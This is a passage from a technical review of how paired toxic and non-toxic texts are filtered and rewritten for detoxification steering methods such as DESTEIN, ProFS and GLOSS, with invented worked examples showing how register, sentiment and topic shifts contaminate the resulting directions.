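ℓ(text) = (1/T) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

and the filter keeps a pair if

|ℓ(toxic) − ℓ(non-toxic)| ≤ δ.

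The log-probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Text | Tokens | Total | Per token | Gap per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That is a stupid idea (toxic half) | 5 | −14.0 | −2.8 | |
| I disagree with that idea | 5 | −14.5 | −2.9 | 0.1 |
| That idea does not seem to me to be one that we should pursue | 14 | −36.4 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| With that idea disagree I | 5 | −30.0 | −6.0 | 3.2 |

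With δ = 0.5, the filter keeps the first two rewrites and drops the scrambled one, whose words are on average about 25 times less likely than those of the toxic text (e^3.2 ≈ 25). A limit on totals could not remove the scrambled rewrite without also removing the long one, because the long rewrite's total is 22.4 below that of the toxic text, while the scrambled rewrite's is only 16.0 below.

The DESTEIN paper requires only that the two texts in a pair have "similar likelihood levels". It does not specify which model computes the likelihoods, whether they are adjusted for length, how large a gap is acceptable or how many pairs passed the filter. Its ablations remove several components of the method but not this filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

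Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of fluency. An insult can make a fluent text improbable, so the filter can remove the pairs that differ most in toxicity. Two texts can also be equally improbable for different reasons, such as a misspelling in one and a rare formal word in the other.

The choice of scoring model also affects which pairs pass the filter. DESTEIN generated its toxic texts with GPT-2 large, using a sampling method that excludes the least likely words at each step. If GPT-2 large also computed the likelihoods, its own texts would tend to score well, and GPT-4's rewrites would pass only if they were about as predictable under GPT-2 large.

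### Copied words and reversed meanings

Similarity scores tend to be high when two texts share most of their words, even if the remaining words change the meaning. The human evaluation by Logacheva and colleagues used 200 sentences and covered five rewriting methods, while the automatic scores come from the full test set.

| Rewriting method | Automatic similarity | Judged to keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|
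| Deleting swear words | 0.93 | 44.5% |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 92.5% |
| BART trained on checked ParaNMT pairs | 0.81 | 70.5% |
| CondBERT, which replaces toxic words | 0.77 | 25.0% |
| ParaGeDi, which rewrites the whole sentence | 0.71 | 41.5% |

Deletion had the highest similarity, but people found that it kept the meaning less than half the time. CondBERT changed "your types of examples are idiotic" to "your types of examples are very interesting", which keeps five of the six original words but reverses the speaker's opinion.

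Human-written rewrites averaged 0.77, the same as CondBERT's. A minimum similarity of 0.8 would therefore remove many good human rewrites and keep most of the deletions. The upper limit of 0.8 in the ParaNMT search filters out near-copies but does not detect reversals either. A model trained to recognise contradictions might catch more of them.

Language models can also grade meaning in more detail. Dementieva and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to rate the 600 human rewrites in the French data. It rated 10.8% as having the same content, 61.6% as slightly changed in tone, 24.3% as less emotionally intense, and the remaining 3.3% as losing some content. A yes-or-no check would probably treat the first three groups alike, although they could affect a detoxification direction differently.

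### Errors in toxicity classifiers

Toxicity classifiers make systematic errors as well as random ones. Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Words for some identity groups appeared disproportionately often in its toxic training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

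Filtering can build such errors into the pairs. For example, the invented sentence "My gay neighbour is a fool" could be rewritten as "My gay neighbour is mistaken" or "My neighbour is mistaken". If the word "gay" pushes the first rewrite above the toxicity threshold, the filter keeps only the second. Over many pairs, the direction would then point away from mentions of gay people as well as insults, and a steered model might avoid harmless mentions. The filter would similarly favour rewrites that replace a dialect with standard English over those that keep it.

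Choosing only the highest-scoring texts makes matters worse. Write the classifier's score as c = t + b, where t is the true toxicity and b the error. If t and b are independent and normally distributed, the expected error of a text with score c is

E[b | c] = E[b] + σ_b² / (σ_t² + σ_b²) · (c − E[c]).

If errors account for 20% of the variance in scores, they also account on average for 20% of the amount by which a selected text's score exceeds the mean. DESTEIN selects the top 5% of its samples, so the toxic halves of its pairs should contain more texts that Perspective scores too high than a random sample would.

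In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) still listed "high dependence on the biases and calibration of the specific classifier" among the weaknesses of the usual toxicity score. They proposed measuring how much a rewrite improves on the original's score. This helps when both texts mention the same group, because much of the classifier's error cancels. Suppose the sentence about the neighbour scores 0.90 and its faithful rewrite 0.45. The rewrite fails a threshold of 0.3 but passes a test that requires a fall of at least 0.4. But the rewrite without "gay" might score 0.20, so a filter that keeps the largest falls would still select it over the faithful one.

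Protasov and colleagues compared scores with human judgements separately for each language, but not for dialects or for texts that mention particular groups. Their results therefore do not show how much of the bias found in 2018 and 2019 remains in newer classifiers.

### Agreement with human judgement

Protasov and colleagues used native speakers' ratings of rewrites from 20 systems that entered the 2024 competition. The ratings covered fluency, meaning and toxicity for 16,600 pairs in nine languages. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) to measure how closely each automatic score followed these ratings.

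The 2024 version of J had the lowest correlation of the three joint scores tested in every language. This was partly because ChrF's correlation with human fluency ratings was near zero in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. ChrF penalises a good rewrite that uses different words from the human one. Comparing a rewrite's toxicity with that of the original and the human rewrite improved agreement in every language except English.

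The result for meaning is more encouraging. Plain similarity between the toxic text and its rewrite, which needs no human reference, agreed best with human judgements in five of the nine languages. Protasov and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the annotators favoured rewrites close to the original wording. If so, some of the agreement arose because both the metric and the annotators gave high scores to rewrites that changed little.

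Language models did better than the other scores on some tasks. GPT-4.1 mini agreed well with people on which of two texts was more toxic. This comparison suits matched pairs because it needs only the two texts. But the ranking of methods changed between datasets. The new toxicity score did worse than nearly all the language models on the Russian part of the 2024 data, but better than both language models tested on an older Russian dataset.

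Fluency remains the hardest of the three to judge automatically. In tests by Dementieva and colleagues, no unmodified language model reached a correlation of 0.35 with human fluency ratings in any language. Part of the problem may be that the data gives a judge little variation to detect, since only 984 of the 12,279 pairs in their training set had a rewrite less fluent than its original.

The choice of automatic judge can also change which system ranks highest. The organisers of the 2025 competition ranked the entries twice, first with automatic metrics and then with a Llama model trained on human ratings from 2024. On the six languages without training pairs, one team rose from eighth place to third in the second ranking. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes a system that came first in several languages under the automatic metrics but dropped to third overall with the Llama judge.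 If filters differ as much on individual pairs, two projects that start with the same candidates could end up with quite different datasets.

### Selecting and scoring with one classifier

Biased selection is harder to notice when the classifier used to select pairs is also used to evaluate the result, as Perspective is for DESTEIN. If the direction captures something that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic, steering removes it and Perspective's toxicity scores fall.

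Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to the toxicity score of any text in a certain dialect. Before steering, a model's outputs have an average true toxicity of 0.50, and 40% of them are in the dialect, so the average measured score is 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62. After steering, true toxicity is 0.40 and only 10% of outputs are in the dialect, so the measured score is 0.40 + 0.03 = 0.43. The measured score falls by 0.19, but almost half of that fall occurs because fewer outputs are in the dialect.

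Using a second classifier solves the problem only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Logacheva and colleagues trained one classifier to select toxic sentences and another to score rewriting systems, each on a different half of Jigsaw's data. The two classifiers therefore could not memorise the same examples, but both were trained on labels from the same annotation project and could share its biases. The classifier for TextDetox 2025 was trained on about 5,000 texts per language, drawn from many of the same corpora as the competition's toxic sentences. A more independent test would use human raters, or a classifier trained on labels from other annotators, and would include harmless texts that mention identity groups or use a dialect.

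Some evidence for DESTEIN comes from outside this loop. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini compare its continuations for 100 prompts with those of two earlier detoxification methods, DisCup and DExperts. GPT-4 chose DESTEIN over DisCup in 72% of comparisons and over DExperts in 79%, but GPT-4 had also written the non-toxic halves of DESTEIN's pairs. Gemini, which had no part in building the pairs, chose DESTEIN in 64% and 63% of comparisons, or about 75% excluding ties. Each verdict combined toxicity and relevance, so these figures support DESTEIN's advantage over the older methods but don't show how much of the drop in Perspective's score was a real drop in toxicity.

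## How rewriting changes meaning, register and topic

Even a rewrite that passes every filter usually differs from its original in more than toxicity. How much it has to differ depends on what the toxic words contribute to the sentence. If a swear word only adds emphasis, a rewriter can delete it without changing the meaning. An insult usually also expresses a judgement, which a rewriter can keep only in a weaker form. In a threat or a demeaning claim, the message itself is toxic, so no non-toxic sentence means the same thing.

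### Emphasis, judgement and toxic content

One toxic sentence in ParaDetox is "you gotta admit that was hilarious though!" with a swear word before "hilarious". One crowd worker deleted only the swear word, and another replaced it with "very". Both rewrites keep the original claim. The ParaDetox project's web page, *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, has a similar pair in which "This is really scaring me" replaces a vulgar idiom for being frightened.

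Swear words can also stand in for a pronoun or express a judgment, and a list of swear words cannot distinguish these uses. Logacheva and colleagues tested rewriting systems on a complaint that someone had not done a thing for Palestine, with a swear word in place of "a thing". Deleting the word left "he hasn t done for palestine", whereas BART trained on ParaDetox replaced it with "anything". In a remark about the economies of Venezuela and Iraq, the swear word alone expressed the judgment. BART wrote that the economies "are still bad", while the older system ParaGeDi wrote that they were "still intact", which is close to the opposite.

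A curse can also be the only part of a sentence that expresses an attitude. In one example pair that Dementieva and colleagues gave GPT-4, the toxic sentence begins "damn those young mothers driving their children to daycare". The rewrite only deletes "damn", so it still describes the mothers but no longer expresses a view of them.

Rewriters often soften an insult by turning it into negated praise. In APPDIA, experts changed a vulgar dismissal of someone's character to "So you're not a great person." In an Amharic pair, "you trash" became "you are not a good person". Taken literally, the APPDIA rewrite makes a weaker claim than the original, since someone who is not great may still be decent, although many readers will recognize the understatement. The Amharic rewrite also turns a form of address into an explicit statement.

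A rewrite can also remove the judgement altogether. Atwell and colleagues give the example of a comment asking what country someone lives in, with several contemptuous words about the place. The rewrite, "What country do you live in?", changes the comment from a taunt to a request for information.

Demeaning claims often contain no rude word that a rewriter could replace. ParaDetox workers could not detoxify "Obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", for example, because of its content. A polite version would still demean feminists unless it changed the claim.

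It is not always clear, even to experts, whether a comment can be detoxified without changing its intent. The APPDIA sociolinguists were supposed to discard comments whose intent they could not preserve, but they kept one that urged protesters to drag a politician out of his home and put him on public trial. They rewrote it as "Peaceful protest won't work. Protesters should go for a public trial". The rewrite keeps the impatience with peaceful protest and the demand for a trial but drops the call for force. Whether it preserves the intent depends on which of these the commenter cared about.

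Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization*, avoided the problem by aiming only to make posts less hateful, because they feared that pushing users to harmless language might backfire. Annotators scored each post from 1 to 10, and posts above 5 received a rewrite meant to score 5 or less. For example, a call for an immigrant to be killed scored 8, and its rewrite, "This immigrant should be punished", scored 4. Slogans about building a border wall also scored 8, and were rewritten as "Ask them to leave the nation", which scored 4.

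The rewrites in these pairs keep a weaker form of the hostile message, so many annotators would call both halves toxic. The pairs could show how a text becomes less hateful, but the rewrites are poor examples of non-toxic text. The researchers also left 1,396 of the 4,423 hateful posts without a rewrite, because those posts contained no identifiable hateful phrase or were not intense enough.

None of these corpora mark which of their pairs involve emphasis, judgement or toxic content. The nearest thing is an analysis by Dementieva and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe the texts and then grouped the toxic ones automatically. They found three groups in English:

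- hostile and vulgar texts, which mostly needed deletions;
- condescending or derogatory texts, which needed more rephrasing;
- casual and playful texts, to which rewriters could add a polite expression after removing the toxic part.

The first two roughly match emphasis and judgement. Every text in the analysis already had a rewrite, so sentences whose content was too toxic to rewrite could hardly form their own group.

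### Why register changes

Researchers define detoxification partly as a change of register. In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva and colleagues describe the task as paraphrasing a text from a toxic surface form, such as one with rude words, "to the neutral register". Their first requirement for a rewrite is a neutral style, followed by keeping the content and staying fluent.

Rewriters' instructions do not always match this definition. ParaDetox asked workers for a text that does not sound offensive. *MultiParaDetox* calls the corresponding task "Rewrite text in a polite way", and politeness goes further than neutrality. The difference matters for a blunt demand such as "delete the page and shut up". One ParaDetox worker wrote "Delete the page and stay silent", which keeps both demands and is still blunt. Another wrote "please delete the page", which adds "please" but drops the demand for silence.

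Workers also changed the register of inoffensive parts of the text. Logacheva and colleagues found that workers often corrected capitalization, punctuation and typing errors, such as changing "dont" to "don't", and tended to replace colloquial phrases with more formal, standard ones. These changes make the non-toxic half look more like edited prose.

The rewrites are rarely formal, however. Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 describe both halves of 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages, using keywords from a fixed list that included "formal". In every language, "insulting" was among the four most common descriptions of the toxic halves' language, and "informal" was among the four most common for the rewrites. "Formal" was not in the top four for the rewrites in any language. Human rewriting therefore seems to turn abusive language into ordinary casual language.

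These labels are only a rough guide to register, because a vulgar sentence is usually also informal and GPT-4 may have mentioned only its most striking feature. Neither research team scored both halves of its pairs for formality, so the size of the shift in register is unknown.

A rewriter can remove toxicity without changing register. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) treats the two as separate qualities in its human ratings of a model's continuations of a text. The rating instructions define style as tone, word choice, grammar and sentence structure. A colloquial opening should have a colloquial continuation. Some ParaDetox rewrites would meet this standard. One worker turned slangy praise for a ham sandwich into "Dude ham sandwich is good", which drops the swear word but keeps "dude" and the missing article.

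### What differs between the two halves

Length is the easiest difference to measure. In the human-written corpora, the non-toxic half is usually shorter.

| Corpus | Toxic half, mean tokens | Non-toxic half, mean tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, Jigsaw | 12.0 | 10.4 | −13% |
| ParaDetox, Reddit | 12.4 | 10.7 | −14% |
| ParaDetox, Twitter | 11.9 | 10.1 | −15% |
| Checked ParaNMT pairs | 12.7 | 11.7 | −8% |
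| MultiParaDetox, Russian | 10.1 | 9.7 | −4% |
| MultiParaDetox, Ukrainian | 12.5 | 10.8 | −14% |
| MultiParaDetox, Spanish | 11.7 | 9.6 | −18% |

Deleted swear words cannot explain all of the shortening. The Jigsaw sentences shrank almost as much as the Reddit ones, although only 2.3% of the Jigsaw edits deleted a common swear word, compared with 19% for Reddit. Workers must have shortened the Jigsaw sentences in other ways, such as cutting longer phrases. In the nine-language collection, however, the Chinese rewrites are longer than the originals, so pooling the languages would reduce the average difference in length.

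Common swear words account for only a minority of the edits in ParaDetox. The other edited words include both insults such as "idiot" and harmless words, and nobody has separated the two groups, so the share of edits unrelated to toxicity is unknown.

In all nine languages, GPT-4 most often labelled the sentiment of the toxic halves "hostile" and that of the rewrites "negative". "Positive" was among the four most common labels only for the English and Spanish rewrites. Human rewriters thus seem to have kept most complaints as complaints, whereas DESTEIN explicitly asked GPT-4 to write in a positive manner. The published lists only rank the labels, so they do not show how many sentences changed from negative to neutral or positive.

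GPT-4 also rated how toxic each half of the pairs was. In English, the share rated highly toxic fell from 52% to 6% after rewriting, and in German from 70% to 32%. In Chinese it stayed at 45%, while the share rated low fell from 20% to 7%. By these ratings, the Chinese rewrites were no milder than the originals, which contradicts the researchers' statement that toxicity fell in every language. The published table may be wrong, since its three figures for the Ukrainian rewrites add up to 120%. Native speakers agreed with 98% of GPT-4's descriptions but noticed that it overreacted to certain words.

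The evidence that rewriting removes topic words is mostly anecdotal, and neither ParaDetox nor APPDIA counted how many disappeared. Some ParaDetox workers replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that these workers considered any sensitive subject inappropriate. In APPDIA, a complaint about people who think "everything is propaganda" became one about people who think "everything has a hidden plan". "Propaganda" is not rude, and without it the sentence is no longer clearly about politics.

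Losing topic words in a rewrite matters more when toxicity is correlated with topic. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) argues that removing toxic posts distorts online discussion if people discuss some subjects in more toxic language than others. This would be true even if everyone agreed on what counts as hate speech. Rewriting a post should avoid the distortion by keeping its subject, but only if the rewriter does not treat the subject itself as offensive.

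Rewriting can also change how often the texts mention particular groups. The most frequent toxic expressions that GPT-4 extracted from the German texts include the words for "asylum seekers" and "lying press", and the Chinese list includes a word for gay men. These lists cover only the toxic halves, so they don't show how rewriters handled such words. If rewriters usually deleted them instead of using a more respectful name for the same group, the non-toxic halves mention these groups less often.

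No published study appears to count group mentions, hedges or dialect markers in the two halves of detoxification pairs. Individual examples suggest that rewriting may add hedges. For example, ParaGeDi turned a vulgar condemnation of discrimination into a statement that it is "a bit of a bad thing", while BART wrote "Discrimination is bad!" Rewriting reduces typing errors and may also reduce dialect markers, because a worker who standardises spelling and grammar can easily remove both.

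Schoch, Du and Ji (2021), in *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, examined six collections of paired texts, none of them about toxicity. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two sides apart from properties such as word length, readability, parts of speech and pronouns. Using all these properties, the classifiers reached 81% accuracy on informal sentences and their formal rewrites, and 64% on biased Wikipedia sentences and their neutral versions, where guessing would give 50%. Sentence length alone gave 52% and 56% on the two sets of formality pairs, so it accounted for only a small part of the difference. Applying this method to detoxification pairs would require hiding the toxic words first, since a classifier could otherwise tell the two sides apart from those words alone.

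Rewriting systems can change more of a text than people do but remove no more toxicity. Atwell and colleagues measured how much the rewrites overlapped with the originals using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, with a maximum of 100.

| Rewriter | Overlap with the original (BLEU) | Rewrites classified as inoffensive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert sociolinguists | 60.1 | 68% |
| BART | 76.2 | 45% |
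| T5 | 74.8 | 51% |
| DialoGPT | 45.3 | 66% |

DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, removed about as much offence as the experts but kept much less of the original wording. BART and T5 kept more of the wording but left more of the offence. The comparison is approximate because the experts were scored on the whole dataset and the models on only a tenth of it.

DialoGPT also lost meaning that depended on the conversation. In one case, a commenter replied "This is evil" to a post about emotionally manipulative behaviour, and the model's rewrite no longer referred to that behaviour. Nobody can check for this kind of loss in corpora that leave out the conversation.

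### Can meaning and style be separated?

Calling detoxification a change of style assumes that the same message can appear in a toxic and a non-toxic style. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, state this assumption as a requirement that style be "orthogonal" to meaning, so that any relevant information could be expressed in any style. Under this assumption, each sentence has a position in a space of meanings and a separate style coordinate, and rewriting changes only the style coordinate.

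They argue that sentiment does not meet this requirement, even though researchers often treat it as a style. "This place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy" are similar in style but say different things. Calling sentiment a style would mean claiming that "this place has candy" carries all the meaning of both sentences. A system based on that claim might accept "this place has cotton candy" as a faithful rewrite of the praise.

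The same test can be applied to toxicity, although Tikhonov and Yamshchikov do not discuss it. Swearing for emphasis passes because removing the swear word leaves the claim intact. "This place has stupid rules" fails, like the candy example, because "this place has rules" drops the criticism. Replacing "stupid" with "unwise" would keep some of the criticism, but a threat has no polite equivalent.

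Toxicity is often part of what a text says, so critics can object to the assumption that it is only a matter of style. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) explains that hate speech can work through stereotypes and sarcasm, without slurs or profanity. A text with explicit vocabulary may also not be hateful, for example when members of a group reclaim a term that others use against them. Rude wording and hateful content can thus occur separately. The label "toxic" covers both the wording, which may well be a matter of style, and the content, which is not.

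In practice, a rewrite doesn't need to preserve everything. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review, reports that it is unclear whether style and content can be separated, and that newer systems change style without trying to separate them. *Demarked* (2024) describes detoxification as lowering toxicity while keeping content and fluency "as much as feasible". On this view, a rewriter should keep the non-toxic part of the message and may drop the rest.

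This standard works for most existing pairs, but it doesn't specify which part of a message is non-toxic. In one ParaDetox example, the writer complained that a computer and a phone were both broken, then added a rude exclamation. Of the three accepted rewrites, one replaced the exclamation with "So disappointed!", another replaced it with "what is this?", and the third left it out. All three remove the toxicity and keep the facts, but they differ in how much of the writer's frustration they keep. *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning* (2021) identifies the underlying difficulty, that nobody has clearly defined how the content that depends on style relates to the content that does not.

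The ideal partner for a sentence like the invented "Only a fool would vote for this plan" differs under the three views. If style and meaning must separate cleanly, the sentence has no ideal partner, because its contempt for the plan's voters is part of the claim. It should be left out, and the remaining pairs would mostly show the removal of rude words. If toxicity is part of the content, the partner should keep the topic and register but deliberately contradict the contempt, as in "You don't have to be a fool to vote for this plan". If keeping the non-toxic part is enough, "Voting for this plan would be a mistake" is a good partner, since it still criticises the plan without insulting its voters.

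The last standard is the most practical, because it allows pairs for insults as well as swearing. Its drawback is a systematic loss of meaning. Insults are nearly always negative judgements, so rewrites that drop or soften them will tend to be less critical than their originals.

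## How changes in meaning and style enter the direction

Rewriting a toxic text to remove its toxicity can also soften its criticism, correct its spelling or drop a topic word. These changes alter the text's activation, so the difference vector includes their effects as well as the loss of toxicity.

### What subtraction cancels

The sums of common-word, toxic, context and noise parts that Uppaal and colleagues use to describe a pair form a factor model, a statistical model that explains many measurements by a few hidden quantities. In symbols, the two activations are

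h(toxic) = a₁μ + Bf + Cg + u₁

h(non-toxic) = a₂μ + Cg + u₂

Here μ is the average non-toxic activation (the common-word part), and the numbers a₁ and a₂ set how much of it each text contains. The columns of B are toxic directions, and f lists how strongly the toxic text uses each of them. C and g do the same for the context, and u₁ and u₂ are noise. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

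(a₁ − a₂)μ + Bf + (u₁ − u₂).

The context disappears because both lines contain the same Cg, and ProFS then removes the μ term.

If rewriting changes the context from g₁ to g₂, the context no longer cancels, and the difference is

(a₁ − a₂)μ + Bf + C(g₁ − g₂) + (u₁ − u₂).

The model has no separate terms for register, sentiment or length, so any change in these that isn't due to common words must go into C(g₁ − g₂) or the noise. The C(g₁ − g₂) term is the sum of its average over all the pairs and each pair's deviation from that average. The mean-difference estimator keeps the average and cancels most of the deviations, while the singular-vector estimator keeps both because it uses squares.

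Uppaal and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error in the estimated toxic subspace. Up to a constant factor, the bound is the size of the noise divided by the size of the toxic signal. With N pairs and D dimensions, independent noise grows like √N + √D and the signal like √(ND), so the bound shrinks as N increases. But a context shift that is the same in every pair grows like √N. D is fixed for a given model, so the signal also grows like √N, and the ratio of the shift to the signal is the same with 50 pairs as with 50,000.

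*Projecting Out the Malice*, which presents a later method called GLOSS, uses nearly the same model. It explicitly assumes that the toxic, context and common-word directions are at right angles to one another, that the amounts of toxicity and context in a text are independent, and that both texts in a pair share their context. Rewriting clearly violates the last assumption. The other two are doubtful because swear words are informal as well as toxic, and people discuss some subjects more rudely than others.

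GLOSS also multiplies the toxic part by a number α that depends on the layer. When α is small, the layer hardly represents toxicity, and the difference is mostly noise. By the same reasoning, a layer that represents formality strongly and toxicity weakly would give a direction that mostly reflects formality.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have four perpendicular axes for toxicity, informality, negative sentiment and content. The table gives invented values for the toxic text's activation minus its rewrite's activation on each axis. The content change might be a topic word that some rewrites drop and others add.

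| Axis | Difference in each pair | Mean over many pairs | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Informality | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Negative sentiment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Content | +3 or −3, equally often | about 0 | 9 |

The mean difference is (2, 1.5, 1, 0), and its length is √(4 + 2.25 + 1) = √7.25 = 2.69. Its cosine with the toxicity axis is 2/2.69 = 0.74. Toxicity accounts for 55% of the direction's squared length, informality for 31% and negative sentiment for 14%.

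Collecting more pairs reduces only the content part of the mean, which is typically about 3/√n, or 0.67 with 20 pairs and 0.13 with 500. The mean's cosine with toxicity rises from about 0.72 to 0.74 and can go no higher, because the changes in informality and sentiment are the same in every pair and don't average out.

The singular-vector estimator finds the direction with the largest mean square. The three constant changes always occur together, so they act as a single vector with a mean square of 7.25. Content has a mean square of 9, so the top singular vector is the content axis, which is unrelated to toxicity. The second singular vector is the same mixture as the mean difference, again with a cosine of 0.74. PCA that subtracts the mean first does even worse, because it removes the three constant changes completely and returns the content axis however small the content changes are. This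 is an extreme case of the failure that Im and Li saw in their corrigibility data.

In a small sample, positive and negative content changes rarely balance. If the content change were positive in 12 of 20 pairs and negative in the other 8, the top singular vector would tilt about 31 degrees from the content axis toward the mixture, and its cosine with toxicity would be 0.38.

The result also depends on all the content changes lying along one axis. If the same total were spread evenly over nine axes, each would have a mean square of 1, and the mixture would come first. Real rewrites change many different subjects, so a varied corpus is probably closer to this even spread. A corpus about a single subject is riskier, because its content changes are more likely to resemble each other.

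Steering along the mixture lowers informality by 0.75 and negative sentiment by 0.5 for every unit of toxicity it removes. Projecting out the mixture moves a toxic text that is neutral in register and sentiment from (2, 0, 0) on the first three axes to (0.90, −0.83, −0.55), so the text keeps 45% of its toxicity and becomes more formal and more positive. The same projection moves a harmless casual text from (0, 1.5, 0) to (−0.62, 1.03, −0.31), so the text loses almost a third of its informality although it had no toxicity to remove.

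### Which pairs ProFS analysed

Researchers often interpret a direction by comparing it with a language model's output vectors. The model has one for each token in its vocabulary and uses them to predict the next token. The dot product of the direction and each output vector gives that token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the direction. Uppaal and colleagues applied this method to the difference vectors from 500 pairs in GPT-2 medium, and repeated it with 500 other texts and at a different layer.

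| Vector | Nearest words, layer 14 | Layer 14, other texts | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average non-toxic activation | Punctuation, "and", "the" | Punctuation, "and", "the" | Punctuation, "and", "the" |
| First singular vector | Swear words, sexual insults | Swear words, sexual insults | Swear words, sexual insults |
| Second | Swear words, "stupid", "really", "kinda" | Swear words, "messed", "really", "kinda" | Swear words, "stupid" |
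| Third | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" | "Opinion", "disclaimer", "Editors" | Words for sex and sexual violence, "illegally", "nearby" |
| Fourth | "nation", "globalization", "empire" | "ideals", "religions", "democracies" | "additional", "manually", "instructions" |

The researchers count only the first two vectors as toxic at layer 14 but the first three at layer 16, so the cutoff between toxic vectors and context vectors depends on the layer.

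The second vector shows signs of register as well as toxicity. "Really" and "kinda" are common in casual writing and rare in encyclopedias, and neither is an insult. Both words appear in both samples at layer 14, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one sample. If they reflect a consistent difference in register between the two halves, ProFS removes some informality from GPT-2 along with the swearing.

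The pairs themselves could well have caused such a difference. The description of the experiments and the appendix on datasets both cite a set of pairs that Lee and others built in 2024 to study how training reduces toxicity. Its non-toxic texts come from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. PPLM, a method that pushes a language model toward a chosen attribute as it writes, generated the toxic versions. The captions to the word lists cite RealToxicityPrompts instead, probably by mistake, since that collection contains sentence openings for testing models, without matched partners.

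In the published examples from this set, the two texts in a pair share little beyond their opening words. Both texts in one pair begin "National netball associations have", but the non-toxic text goes on to describe a policy on investigating teams after a scandal, while the toxic text describes the cancellation of a world series. In another pair, both texts begin with the name of a video game series, then one describes a trip to a family farm and the other recommends some episodes and contains no insult. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the toxic texts are entirely toxic.

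The model assumes that both texts in a pair have the same context, but these examples clearly do not, so the context term C(g₁ − g₂) must be large in many pairs. Swear words still came first, probably because the subjects changed in a different way each time, as in the example with nine content axes, while the swearing was similar throughout. The differences in context also explain why topics appear as early as the third vector.

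The toxic halves in these examples also read like online reviews, with phrases such as "it's worth a look", while some of the non-toxic halves read like news or reference text. Four published pairs are too few to show how common this is, but such a contrast would produce a constant shift that adding more pairs does not remove.

Uppaal and colleagues recomputed the toxic subspace from other samples of 50 and 500 pairs and got a very similar subspace each time, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual texts. The subspace could still contain more than toxicity, because a difference in register across the whole collection would reappear in every sample.

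### Layers without toxic words

GLOSS reports the words nearest to the top direction at individual layers of GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model from 2025, again using 500 pairs. In Qwen3, the directions from the first layer (layer 0) and the last (layer 27) had no toxic words near them. The nearest words included "selected" and "message" at layer 0, and "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic" at layer 27. At layers 21 and 22, they were mostly swear words.

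*Projecting Out the Malice* summarises this as toxic words in the middle layers and none in the early or late ones, but its published examples only partly fit that pattern. Layer 7 of Qwen3 mapped partly to crude words, but layer 12, closer to the middle, mapped to "ratified" and fragments of administrative vocabulary. In GPT-2, crude words appeared as early as layer 3. The last two layers of GPT-2 mapped to single letters and to words such as "and" and "the", although the method is supposed to remove the common-word component before finding toxic directions.

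The paper's explanation is that some layers represent toxicity too weakly for 500 pairs to reveal it, which is plausible. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and the paper lists the words at only one end of each layer's direction. "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "ratified" are typical of formal reference text, like the non-toxic halves of these pairs, so the words at the opposite ends could be casual or even toxic.

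Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the sign can matter. The researchers looked up both ends of individual vectors inside the feed-forward networks, and some they had classed as non-toxic mapped to harmless fragments at one end and swear words at the other. They did not publish the same check for the layer directions.

The paper also argues that toxic directions from the middle layers work throughout the model. The researchers averaged the activations of 1,000 harmless Wikipedia sentences at the first and last layers, added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer, and looked up the nearest words again. The words changed from harmless to toxic. But this would happen whatever the early layer represented. If E is the matrix of output vectors, then

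E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed.

The second term contains the same swear words that d originally mapped to, and the factor of 100 lets it outweigh the first term. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the early layers themselves use d for toxicity. Comparing the directions themselves gives better evidence that layers share them. Directions from neighbouring middle layers, such as layers 20 and 21 in Qwen3, were nearly identical, while others were less alike.

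### What the nearest words can hide

Even a correct list of nearest words gives little information about side attributes. The mixed direction from the worked example has weights of 0.74 for toxicity, 0.56 for informality and 0.37 for negative sentiment. Suppose a word scores 1 on each property it has and 0 on the others.

| Word | Toxic | Informal | Negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swear word used as an insult | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
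| A formal insult such as "contemptible" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.11 |
| "Kinda" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |

The top of the list would be all swear words, even though 45% of the direction is something other than toxicity. Swear words are toxic, informal and negative, so we would expect any mixture of these properties to rank them at the top. Even a direction made of equal parts informality and negative sentiment, with no toxicity, would give them the highest possible score. The casual words in the ProFS lists are informative because they do not combine all three properties.

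A list of the words nearest to a direction also cannot show properties of whole sentences, such as hedging, irony or sentence length, because no single token represents them. A direction could contain all of these, and the list would still consist of whichever tokens scored highest.

A person then has to decide what the words have in common. Uppaal and colleagues label "disclaimer", "Opinion" and "Statement" as topics, but they could equally indicate a type of document or a formal register. They also count the third vector at layer 16 as toxic, although its nearest words include "nearby" and "adjoining". Many of the other words in that list refer to sex or crime and could appear in a news report or a medical text, so deleting the vector might make the model avoid these subjects even in non-toxic text.

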